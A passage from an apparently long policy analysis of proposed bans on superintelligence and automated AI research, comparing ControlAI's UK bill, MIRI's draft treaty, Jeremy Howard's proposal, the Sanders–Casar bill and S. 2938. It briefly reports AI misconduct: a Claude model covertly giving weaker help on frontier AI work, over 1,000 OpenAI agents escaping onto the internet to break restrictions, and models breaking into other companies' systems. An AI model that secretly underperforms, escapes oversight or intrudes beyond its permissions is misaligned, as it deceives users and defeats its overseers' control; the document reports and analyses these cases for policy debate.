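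The bill would make automated AI research a crime only after the Home Secretary specified it in regulations, which are detailed rules made by a minister under an Act. This is because an accelerant must be "of a description specified in regulations". The bill requires the Home Secretary to specify automated AI research but sets no deadline. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, the final step in making a law, but clause 14 would have nothing to apply to until the regulations existed.

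A Home Secretary who never made the regulations would be breaking a legal duty. Campaigners could ask a court to enforce that duty, but this could take a long time. The bill sets six-month deadlines for the self-reporting and whistleblowing schemes. It could have set one for the accelerant regulations too, or defined the offence without requiring regulations.

The precautions over skills also depend on regulations. Before making these regulations, the minister must publish an assessment explaining which dangers they address, how each precaution would reduce those dangers, and why the restrictions go no further than necessary. The minister must review the assessment at least every six months. Frequent reviews suit this field, since Anthropic rewrote its own threshold for research acceleration three times in half a year. Ministers could also add new accelerants, but the bill itself defines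 automated AI research, so changing that definition would probably take another Act.

### Research done abroad

The offences apply only to activities carried out in the UK. Under clause 38, this means that a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must take place there. London researchers who directed agents on an American computing cluster might well be covered, since the location of the computers is only one factor. An executive in California who ordered a London team to automate its research would be covered, because the clause includes people who direct or materially influence work in the UK.

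Work done wholly abroad is lawful under the bill. If Anthropic or OpenAI automated its research entirely in the United States, it could sell the resulting models to British customers. Clause 9 forbids deploying superintelligence but not deploying an ordinary model that AI developed. A British company could also move its research team and computers to another country. If its board stayed in London and approved the budget, a court would have to decide whether that approval was a substantial part of the work.

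On its own, the ban would do little to slow AI development worldwide. ControlAI presents it as the first step towards an international agreement, which the bill would require the government to seek. Ministers would have to hold or help to hold an international meeting on the subject at least twice a year. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, similarly argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI for a ban on British soil followed by a coalition of states. He thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. They may find it harder to agree on automated research, which several companies already regard as a commercial advantage.

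### Cross-references that do not match

Several clauses in the May draft refer to provisions that do not exist or that concern something else.

| Clause | What it refers to | What the drafters probably meant |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3), defining material autonomy | Subsection (3), which is itself | Subsection (2) |
| 6(5), on approving new accelerants | Subsection (5), which is itself | Subsection (4) |
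| 18, on penalties | An offence under section 14(1) | Clause 14, which has no subsections |
| 20(1), on fines | An offence under section 13(7) | Clause 13(9) |
| 25(2)(b), on inspections | An offence under section 14(1) | Clause 14 |
| 34(3)(a), on emergency planning | A definition in section 36 | Clause 35(8) |

In clause 6, the order to specify automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of the definition of an accelerant, where it makes no grammatical sense. It was probably once a separate subsection, which would explain the clause's errors. Every later subsection would have been numbered one higher, and both references would have been correct.

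English courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake if they are sure what Parliament meant, but they are more cautious when the correction would help to convict someone. The reference to "section 14(1)" should be easy to correct, because clause 14 contains only one offence. If a court refused to correct it, clause 14 would create an offence with no stated penalty, though prosecutors could still seek a life sentence by charging the same conduct under clause 7. A company might also challenge an inspection that relied on the faulty reference in clause 25.

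The mistake in clause 20 could matter more. Clause 13(7) only requires the minister to review the assessment of precautions, so it contains no offence. Read literally, clause 20 therefore does not allow a court to fine a developer that ignored the precautions. The reference in clause 6(5) could affect Parliament's control over ministers. New accelerants are meant to need a vote in favour, but the literal wording would leave them under the bill's default procedure, in which regulations take effect unless Parliament objects. A minister could then create, without a vote, a new crime punishable by life imprisonment.

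Committees of MPs routinely correct such errors when they examine bills line by line, and ControlAI may already have corrected some in the version that Sobel presented. The gap between an "objective" and an "activity" would be harder to fix, because the drafters would have to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### Why the government refused to back the bill

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel presented it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the government did not change its position.

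The government had already answered a question about superintelligence in November 2025 by pointing to the existing rules on AI, although it accepted that people might develop such systems and that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in May 2026 that regulations already apply to AI "at the point of use", as Westminster Brief records. Regulating AI at the point of use works for a product that a bank or hospital buys, but it gives regulators little control over research agents that a company runs inside its own laboratory.

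Narayan gave more specific reasons at the Labour Party conference in the autumn, as Breese reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). He said the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, arguing that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

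The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers may train on material that they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law is also limited to the UK, much as the bill is. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but abandoned its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law also has little to do with who does the research, so a company that trained only on licensed data could hand the whole process to AI agents without infringing copyright.

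Narayan's argument about infrastructure is stronger, at least for the largest training runs. But agents can look for better algorithms on small models, without the largest data centres. As an example of how much algorithms can matter, Leahy and Alfour cite the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which fell from about $43,000 to about $73. Searching for such gains is the kind of work clause 14 would restrict.

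The government's case looked weaker still by November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs from three parties listed gaps in the UK's AI safeguards, including controls on how companies train models and use them internally, legal powers to access models, and a power to stop dangerous work. The bill would provide versions of all three. A government could also provide them without banning automated research, and that approach may be closer to the narrower measures ministers had in mind.

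The bill was always unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely do, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November, but a bill of this kind seldom goes any further without a high place on that day's agenda. In July, Sobel had argued that the bill would at least force the government to face the threat. It has had some success in this, since it prompted the minister to explain in public why he thought a ban unnecessary.

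## Bans on AI research by people as well as machines

If the UK bill became law, a laboratory could still search for better training methods as long as its own staff did the work. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, would prohibit that too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states forbid certain kinds of AI research, whether people or machines do it. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the ban might last for decades. No government has adopted the text. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet and offer the draft as an example of what states could sign.

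### Why the treaty restricts research

The treaty's main limit is a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit, as they would ControlAI's licensing thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to build a given model falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a dangerous model would take 10^26 calculations to train today, it would fit under the treaty's limit in a little over four years at the slower rate and in just over one year at the faster rate.

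Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A jump of that size would give governments little time to lower the limit.

Restricting researchers' computers would not reliably prevent such discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, would still have allowed about half of them. The treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Based on Barnett's estimate of the computation involved, 16 H100s could repeat every experiment in the original transformer paper in about 40 minutes.

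Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments. The hardware researchers used was also roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would involve around 1,000 H100s, and a cap might then slow research considerably. But the trend comes from researchers who had plenty of computing power and little reason to use less of it.

### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII restricts only "research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". The treaty defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The article then lists four categories.

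| Restricted research | Words that narrow the category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods for training general-purpose AI | Must "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed | A new network design as important as the transformer |
| Training spread across many sites | Must allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or be designed to evade the computing limits | Training one large model on many small clusters |
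| Making AI-relevant chips and their components | None | A finer manufacturing process |
| Designing AI chips | None | A chip that does more calculations per watt |

Research on a particular application is exempt if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". The treaty's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

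Some restricted research would remain lawful. A Research Controls division in the treaty's technical body would classify each activity as either controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring, or prohibited. Article VIII contains no criteria for this choice, so a chip designer could not tell from the article whether a new project needed monitoring or was illegal. The authors' commentary, however, describes chip design as banned.

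MIRI has also published a broader version of the article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version, *Article VIII*, restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use, such as a training method that makes a chatbot 5% cheaper to run. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

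The November draft would probably allow such a method, which spares a lot of ordinary engineering but also lets small improvements accumulate. A dozen improvements of 10% each multiply to a factor of about three, which is a full year of progress at the rate the draft assumes. Such steady progress is one of the draft's main reasons for restricting research, so the division would have to judge small improvements by their combined effect.

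The first category is also limited to methods "for training". An engineer can make a finished model much more useful without further training by writing better software around it. The commentary suggests the ban should extend to algorithms for running models, but the list does not include those algorithms.

### What the ban no longer has to decide

The main advantage of this approach is that a court does not have to work out who did the research. The same rule covers a new training algorithm whether an engineer, a model, or both together developed it. Nobody has to decide whether an AI played a "major role", as under *A Narrow Path*, or had "material autonomy", as under the UK bill, which lists many of the same research subjects. A company also could not make prohibited work lawful by having an employee approve it.

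Each state would have to prevent prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a company would be responsible for its agents as well as its staff. States also could not fund or host the research, or supply controlled chips for it. If a company in one country hired somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three countries would have to stop the work.

### Who may change the list

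Every member state would have a representative in the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries as methods changed. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could change the boundaries immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If one of them had a lead in a new technique, it could therefore keep that technique off the permanent list.

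Article VIII refers to Article III for the process of changing its categories, but Article III lets the technical body propose changes to implement a list of articles that omits Article VIII. The ordinary procedure may therefore not cover research, though the emergency power clearly does. This is probably a drafting slip that negotiators could easily fix.

Any list of banned research subjects will need frequent changes. The companion version cites AlphaGo, a 2016 Go-playing program whose development does not fit neatly into the stages used to describe language model training today. But an emergency change would take effect before most parliaments could pass a law, so states would have to make the technical body's list directly binding in domestic law. An engineer's project might then become a crime halfway through an experiment. People outside the treaty would also learn from each addition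 which techniques the authorities found most promising.

### Limits on publishing and teaching

The treaty bars states from sharing prohibited research, including by publishing or teaching it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify an exception.

The United States has restricted technical information before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The United States also controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996, but that year a federal judge in California ruled that computer source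 code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An American ban on publishing training algorithms would face the same First Amendment objection.

The need for enriched uranium also reinforced nuclear secrecy, because a bomb design is of little use without it. A better training algorithm, by contrast, is useful to anyone with enough ordinary AI chips.

MIRI argues that the ban need not be perfect. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It estimates that a ban on publishing them would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and leaves the rest to police and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of leading AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. If 0.1% of each group carried on, that would be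 5 staff and 70 attendees, compared with eight authors on the transformer paper.

In a later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) is less optimistic about deterrence, guessing that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. That could still cause a long delay. In the simple economic model that Cotra used to estimate the effect of AI assistance, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. If the same relationship held here, research would continue at 10–32% of its old pace, and the four years in the earlier example would become 13 to 42. The delay would be longer if researchers also lost most of their computing power, and shorter if AI agents replaced the people who had stopped.

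The ban could also obstruct the research needed to lift it. The suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that researchers have a record, over many years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of that work consists of finding new ways to train models. Training on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and later helped make chatbots commercially useful. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so researchers would depend on the Research Controls division's judgement about whether to allow their work as controlled research.

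### Research with more than one use

The exemption for applications depends on reviewers recognising research that will make AI more capable in general, which is hard. The transformer's inventors presented it in 2017 as a way of translating between languages, so a reviewer at the time could reasonably have classed it as a specialised application. Barnett's catalogue also includes byte-pair encoding, a method of splitting text into pieces, which entered AI through translation research.

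Scher suggests that high-risk laboratories register their research plans in advance, but he concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The treaty would also have each state set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A machine translation team that discovered an architecture as significant as the transformer could then report it instead of publishing it, if the team recognised its significance.

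Mathematical research is even harder to classify by use. A faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers would speed up weather forecasts as well as AI training. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no computing to develop, and some were quicker ways of doing the same calculation. A mathematician might develop such a method without thinking about AI.

The two categories for chips would probably do the most damage outside AI. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so research on a better chip for games consoles might be restricted. Improvements in chip manufacturing usually help makers of phones and cars too. The treaty covers hardware because a secret data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. That concern is sensible, but the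 stated hope of "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" seems unrealistic for an industry whose main companies employ about a million people by their own count.

### Finding research that leaves little trace

To enforce the ban, each state would create an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. The treaty also allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country at 24 hours' notice.

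Some of these powers are weaker than they look. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A researcher's home government may also oversee the interviews, which protects the researcher from misconduct by foreign officials. But someone who worked on a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it with their own government listening. The treaty partly compensates by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services.

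The best check is to restrict the use of discoveries. Any training run of more than 10^22 calculations could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before the run began. A team might find a better algorithm on a few chips in a private office, but it would normally need a large cluster to turn the discovery into a frontier model, and inspectors there would notice the unfamiliar algorithm. The team would also need a large cluster to find out whether its algorithm worked at scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

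A secret data centre would defeat this check. Scher considers such centres the hardest problem in verifying the ban, and he calls clusters of around eight H100s "effectively undetectable". Of the 28 measures in his catalogue, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. For laboratories that have declared themselves, he prefers automated review of code and of what their AI models are doing.

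Whistleblowing and interviews depend on people knowing about the research. The treaty allows people to keep using existing models because, when it was written, they did not seem obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and a project made up mostly of AI agents would have hardly any staff who could report it. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the work.

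Scher proposes keeping capable models away from unmonitored chips, or preventing anyone from building such models. He suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. Because these rules limit ability, they bring back the difficulty of proving that a model lacks a skill. Deciding whether someone broke the law under the treaty doesn't require knowing whether a person or an AI did the research, but enforcing the treaty still requires knowing which AI systems could do it.

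Governments could also misuse the system, since a register of researchers, with records of their jobs and interviews, could help a state silence critics or control scientists. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. Safeguards would still be needed, and Scher's later paper warns against political repression and the suppression of legitimate research.

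### Barring only the leading laboratory

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed a much narrower restriction on social media. The laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but leave it open to all other users. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces in full. Howard would prefer to make self-improvement as widely available as possible and does not want to slow it, but he argued that a leading company that does want a slowdown should start with itself.

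Howard was criticising Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5. The company had disclosed that the model would deliberately give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. According to Willison, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's own researchers could use their best model for the same work, so its policy was almost the reverse of Howard's. After protests, the company kept the restriction but made it visible and began sending such requests to an older model.

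Howard's rule depends on a ranking, and the rankings change quickly. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the first week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the same index with 60, one ahead of Opus 5.5 (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). Under the rule, the restriction would have passed from Anthropic to Google in under two weeks, while a research project can take months.

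Different rankings also have different leaders. Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, had Google models in the top three places in mid-November and Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The same month, Epoch AI's hand grading of office work put Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Arena measures what users like, which is a poor guide to a model's skill at AI research. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, measures ability more directly, but its choice of tests could determine which company had to stop. Its October update added two tests, replaced or revised three and removed three others.

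Rankings normally cover only models that outsiders can use. A laboratory could keep its best model private, use it for research and sell a weaker one that ranked second. Howard wants the top model to be open to everyone else, but the rule would give its owner a reason not to release it. Counting unreleased models would prevent this, but someone with access to every laboratory would have to test them.

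Even with a perfect ranking, the frontier would still advance, because the leader could use its own staff, more computing power and its second-best model. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its earlier pace even without AI assistance. Rivals would face no restriction. A chart that Willison reproduces shows that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The rule would not have affected this spending while Anthropic was in the lead.

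Suppose one laboratory's model scores 60 and its nearest rival's scores 59. The rival can use both models in its research and soon reaches 62. It is then the leader and has to stop using its new model, while the first laboratory can now use that model and reaches 64. The frontier has advanced twice, and both companies have obeyed the rule. The frontier would stop advancing only if no rival could overtake the leader, but the rule lets every rival use the leader's best model.

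The rule would work much better for Howard's other aim, which was to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. A company could not use a private lead in AI to extend that lead, and its competitors could keep up more easily. But many more groups could automate their research, including any that ignored safety. To slow progress, the rule would have to cover every laboratory close enough to overtake the leader, which would make it much closer to ControlAI's general rule against AIs improving AIs.

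## Bans on superintelligence as the end result

ControlAI, MIRI and Howard would all restrict research that makes AI more capable, including much that would never produce anything dangerous. Some campaigners and legislators instead define their bans by the result they fear, artificial superintelligence.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the simplest example. It is an open letter from October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The letter has no legal force and does not mention self-improvement.

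The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, is far more detailed. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

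### What counts as superintelligence

Drafters have defined superintelligence by comparing it with human performance, by its power to defeat governments, or by a list of traits.

The 2025 letter describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the bill itself, sets a much lower threshold. Its first definition covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a wide range of fields or tasks. An AI that was as good as an ordinary office worker at many kinds of desk work might qualify.

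Because the summary uses the word "match", its wording would also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hypothetical AI that equals human reasoning. People normally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) draws the same distinction. Some people think AGI has arrived. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Epoch AI's tests of newer models in November suggest otherwise, since none of the six met its standard for an employee.

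The bill itself seems stricter. Stan describes its first definition as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call also writes of AI that "exceeds" human cognition. An AI that only equalled people would then be lawful under this definition. But a court would still have to decide whether to compare the AI with average people or with experts, and how to count domains. If mathematics, programming and science were three domains out of ten, an AI that beat people only at those would not meet the definition. If the court split those three into thirty specialised fields and left the other seven domains alone, the same AI would beat people in 30 of 37 domains and would meet it.

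The bill's second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition in MIRI's draft treaty. The earlier summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, but undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity. A system might undermine a government by spreading effective propaganda.

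Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft UK bill defines superintelligence by a system's power alone. A system is superintelligent if it can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would not have to compare the system with people, but because the definition does not require general intelligence, it might cover a specialised program that could disable the army's communications.

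The verbs in clause 3 also differ greatly in strength. Ordinary criminals "circumvent" the police every day, but hardly anyone could "neutralise" the armed forces, so a court would rely heavily on the words "serious damage". The threshold would also depend on the country's defences. If the authorities secured their computers better, the same hacking system could go from unlawful to lawful.

Alex Sobel, the MP who presented the UK bill, has also proposed an amendment to a separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

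The word "and" matters because current systems may already meet one of these conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident at OpenAI, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Those agents had arguably escaped human oversight, but they had not upended international stability. The stability condition is very vague, though vagueness does less harm in an emergency power than in a criminal offence.

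A US Senate bill from September 2025, S. 2938, uses a list of traits. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to the bill-tracking site LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can do three things:

- work on its own for long stretches in settings without fixed limits
- equal or outdo people at most kinds of mental work
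- potentially modify itself to get around human control

Of these definitions, only this one mentions self-modification. A system must have every listed trait to qualify, so including self-modification narrows the definition. An AI that outperformed everyone at everything but could not modify itself would not count as superintelligent, even if it could build a successor. The word "potentially" widens the definition again, because almost any capable system with access to its own files might be able to modify itself.

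Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and assess, among other dangers, how close they were to superintelligence. The bill would not ban superintelligence, but a developer that refused to take part in the testing could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

| Text | Test for superintelligence | Names self-modification? | Purpose | Status |
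|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Human performance | No | Call for a ban | Open letter |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human performance or power | Only in a separate list of precursor traits | Criminal ban | Introduced September 2026, not enacted |
| UK bill, clause 3 | Power | No | Criminal ban | Presented September 2026, without government support |
| UK kill-switch amendment | Power | No | Emergency shutdown of data centres | Proposed amendment |
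| S. 2938 | List of traits | Yes | Federal testing | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |

### The timing problem

A law that banned only the creation of superintelligence would not be broken until the system it was meant to prevent already existed. Suppose the law consisted of one hypothetical clause, "No person shall create an artificial superintelligence." A company could lawfully train a series of models, each with more help from AI than the last, as long as every model fell short of the definition, however fast the series was improving. Once a model met the definition, someone would have to discover this by testing the model or watching what it does, and a regulator would have to collect enough evidence to act before the authorities could order the company to stop.

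A feedback loop makes the delay more serious. If the gap between model generations starts at six months and halves each time, a regulator that needs two months to investigate a model can finish within each of the first two gaps. The third gap lasts only six weeks, so the next model arrives before the investigation ends. The company may not notice in time either, as happened with OpenAI's agents.

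Proof is harder still if the definition depends on a system's power. A regulator can compare an AI with people by giving both the same tasks, but nobody can safely and fully test whether a system could disempower humanity. Regulators would have to rely on partial tests, such as hacking exercises, and experts would disagree about what the results implied. Under clause 3 of the UK bill, the authorities might also have to seize a system that, by definition, can defeat them.

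The law of attempts would help a little. In England, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime if they intend to commit it and take steps that are more than merely preparatory. A company that announced it was building superintelligence and began the final training run might be guilty. But a company that wanted only a better product, and produced a superintelligent system through automated research, would not have intended the crime. Such accidents are a large part of what worries people about recursive self-improvement.

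### Moving the ban earlier

Drafters have tried several ways to make the law apply before a superintelligence exists. Most of these methods bring back a restriction on what AI can do or on how companies develop it.

One approach is to include systems that are nearly superintelligent. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities. Under this wording, a company could not stay within the law by stopping just before the last round of training. The phrase would also cover some self-improving AI, since a system that can raise its own abilities without human effort is very easy to modify.

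It is still a capability clause, however, because it prohibits a system for what it could become. Regulators would have to find out what modifications were possible, which is the problem of elicitation again, and then decide which were easy. Suppose a model scores 80% of the prohibited level on some agreed scale and can raise its own score by 5% in each round of retraining. It would exceed the prohibited level after five rounds. Most people would call that easy if each round took an afternoon, but they might not if each took a month on thousands of chips. The phrase also fits poorly when a model designs a separate successor, because nobody has modified the first model.

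The bill's pause is an activity clause that restricts development directly, whether people or machines do the work. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, start at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would stop automated research from producing another frontier model, but agents could probably still search for better algorithms on small systems. The pause's length is hard to predict, because departments nearly always have vacancies and a hostile administration could leave posts unfilled.

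After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly, Roll Call reports. The bill would then work much like a licensing scheme, except that no one could get a license for superintelligence.

S. 2938 relies on a forecast, so officials would not have to wait for a finished system. Its testing programme would develop options for government control, including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. Because the programme would produce only options, a mistaken forecast would do little damage unless Congress acted on it.

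The Sanders and Casar bill's most important addition is a ban on precursors. Del Schlangen quotes the wording in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. It bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of them, and internal use by a company counts as deployment.

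The first characteristic on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, but Roll Call and Schlangen describe a ban on systems with these traits.

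This part of the bill is a capability clause much like the one scientists agreed on in Beijing. It covers both an AI that changes itself and an AI that can do the research needed to build another. A laboratory that automated its research would break the law long before it built anything superintelligent, so the definition of superintelligence would hardly matter to it. The sponsors' early summary does not mention self-improvement or automated research. They may have added the list during September, or left it out to keep the summary short.

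"Could lead to" is a very weak condition. By contrast, the UK bill, which also bans the pursuit of automated research, requires that achieving an accelerant would reasonably be expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely. If a court treated the six American characteristics as examples rather than a complete list, a prosecutor could argue that skill at programming or long-term planning also qualified.

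If the crime is creating a superintelligence, covering recklessness as well as intent makes more people liable but does not let the authorities act any sooner. A reckless developer, like a deliberate one, commits the crime only when the system exists.

ControlAI's UK bill punishes the reckless work itself, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone succeeded in building superintelligence. The court would then be judging what the company did, as it would under a clause that bans an activity. Schlangen reports that the American bill also punishes reckless violations. Combined with the precursor ban, this could apply to a developer who suspected that a model could automate research and chose not to find out.

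### Whether the bill covers AI already in use

Acting earlier creates the opposite risk, that a ban on future superintelligence makes today's AI illegal. Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders and Casar bill would do this. He cites the sponsors, who said when they introduced it that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursors, and either one is enough to trigger the ban.

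He accepts that people could debate whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, where METR found that models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, but he points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification. He objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. He also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they had done, and would impose criminal penalties even on people who did not intend to break the law.

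Schlangen is less convincing about research than about hacking. To "automate" AI research could mean doing some of it, as Claude does at Anthropic, or all of it, which no AI does. The sponsors' statement supports the first, wider reading, but American courts normally give a press release much less weight than the words of the statute. In their September announcement, the sponsors reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems. A single trait is enough for the ban to apply, so those models would probably be unlawful whatever "automate" means.

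Casar partly addressed the issue two months before Schlangen's article. He said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reports. Most AI would be unaffected, including a program that only reads medical scans. But Casar was describing the pause, not the permanent ban on precursors that Schlangen objects to. That ban could prevent anyone from supplying a general frontier model to a hospital that used it to look for new drugs.

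The sponsors may well want to ban some current models. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar described existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and called for an immediate ban on such systems. If the sponsors do want this, the bill's reach is deliberate, but it would be easier to defend if they said so plainly, since the title refers only to superintelligence.

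Schlangen's general objection to punishing capability is also too broad, because it would rule out the many laws that forbid people to possess dangerous things before they have hurt anyone. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison works for a system whose only notable ability is designing weapons, but it is much weaker for a general coding model, which many people use for harmless work.

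### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

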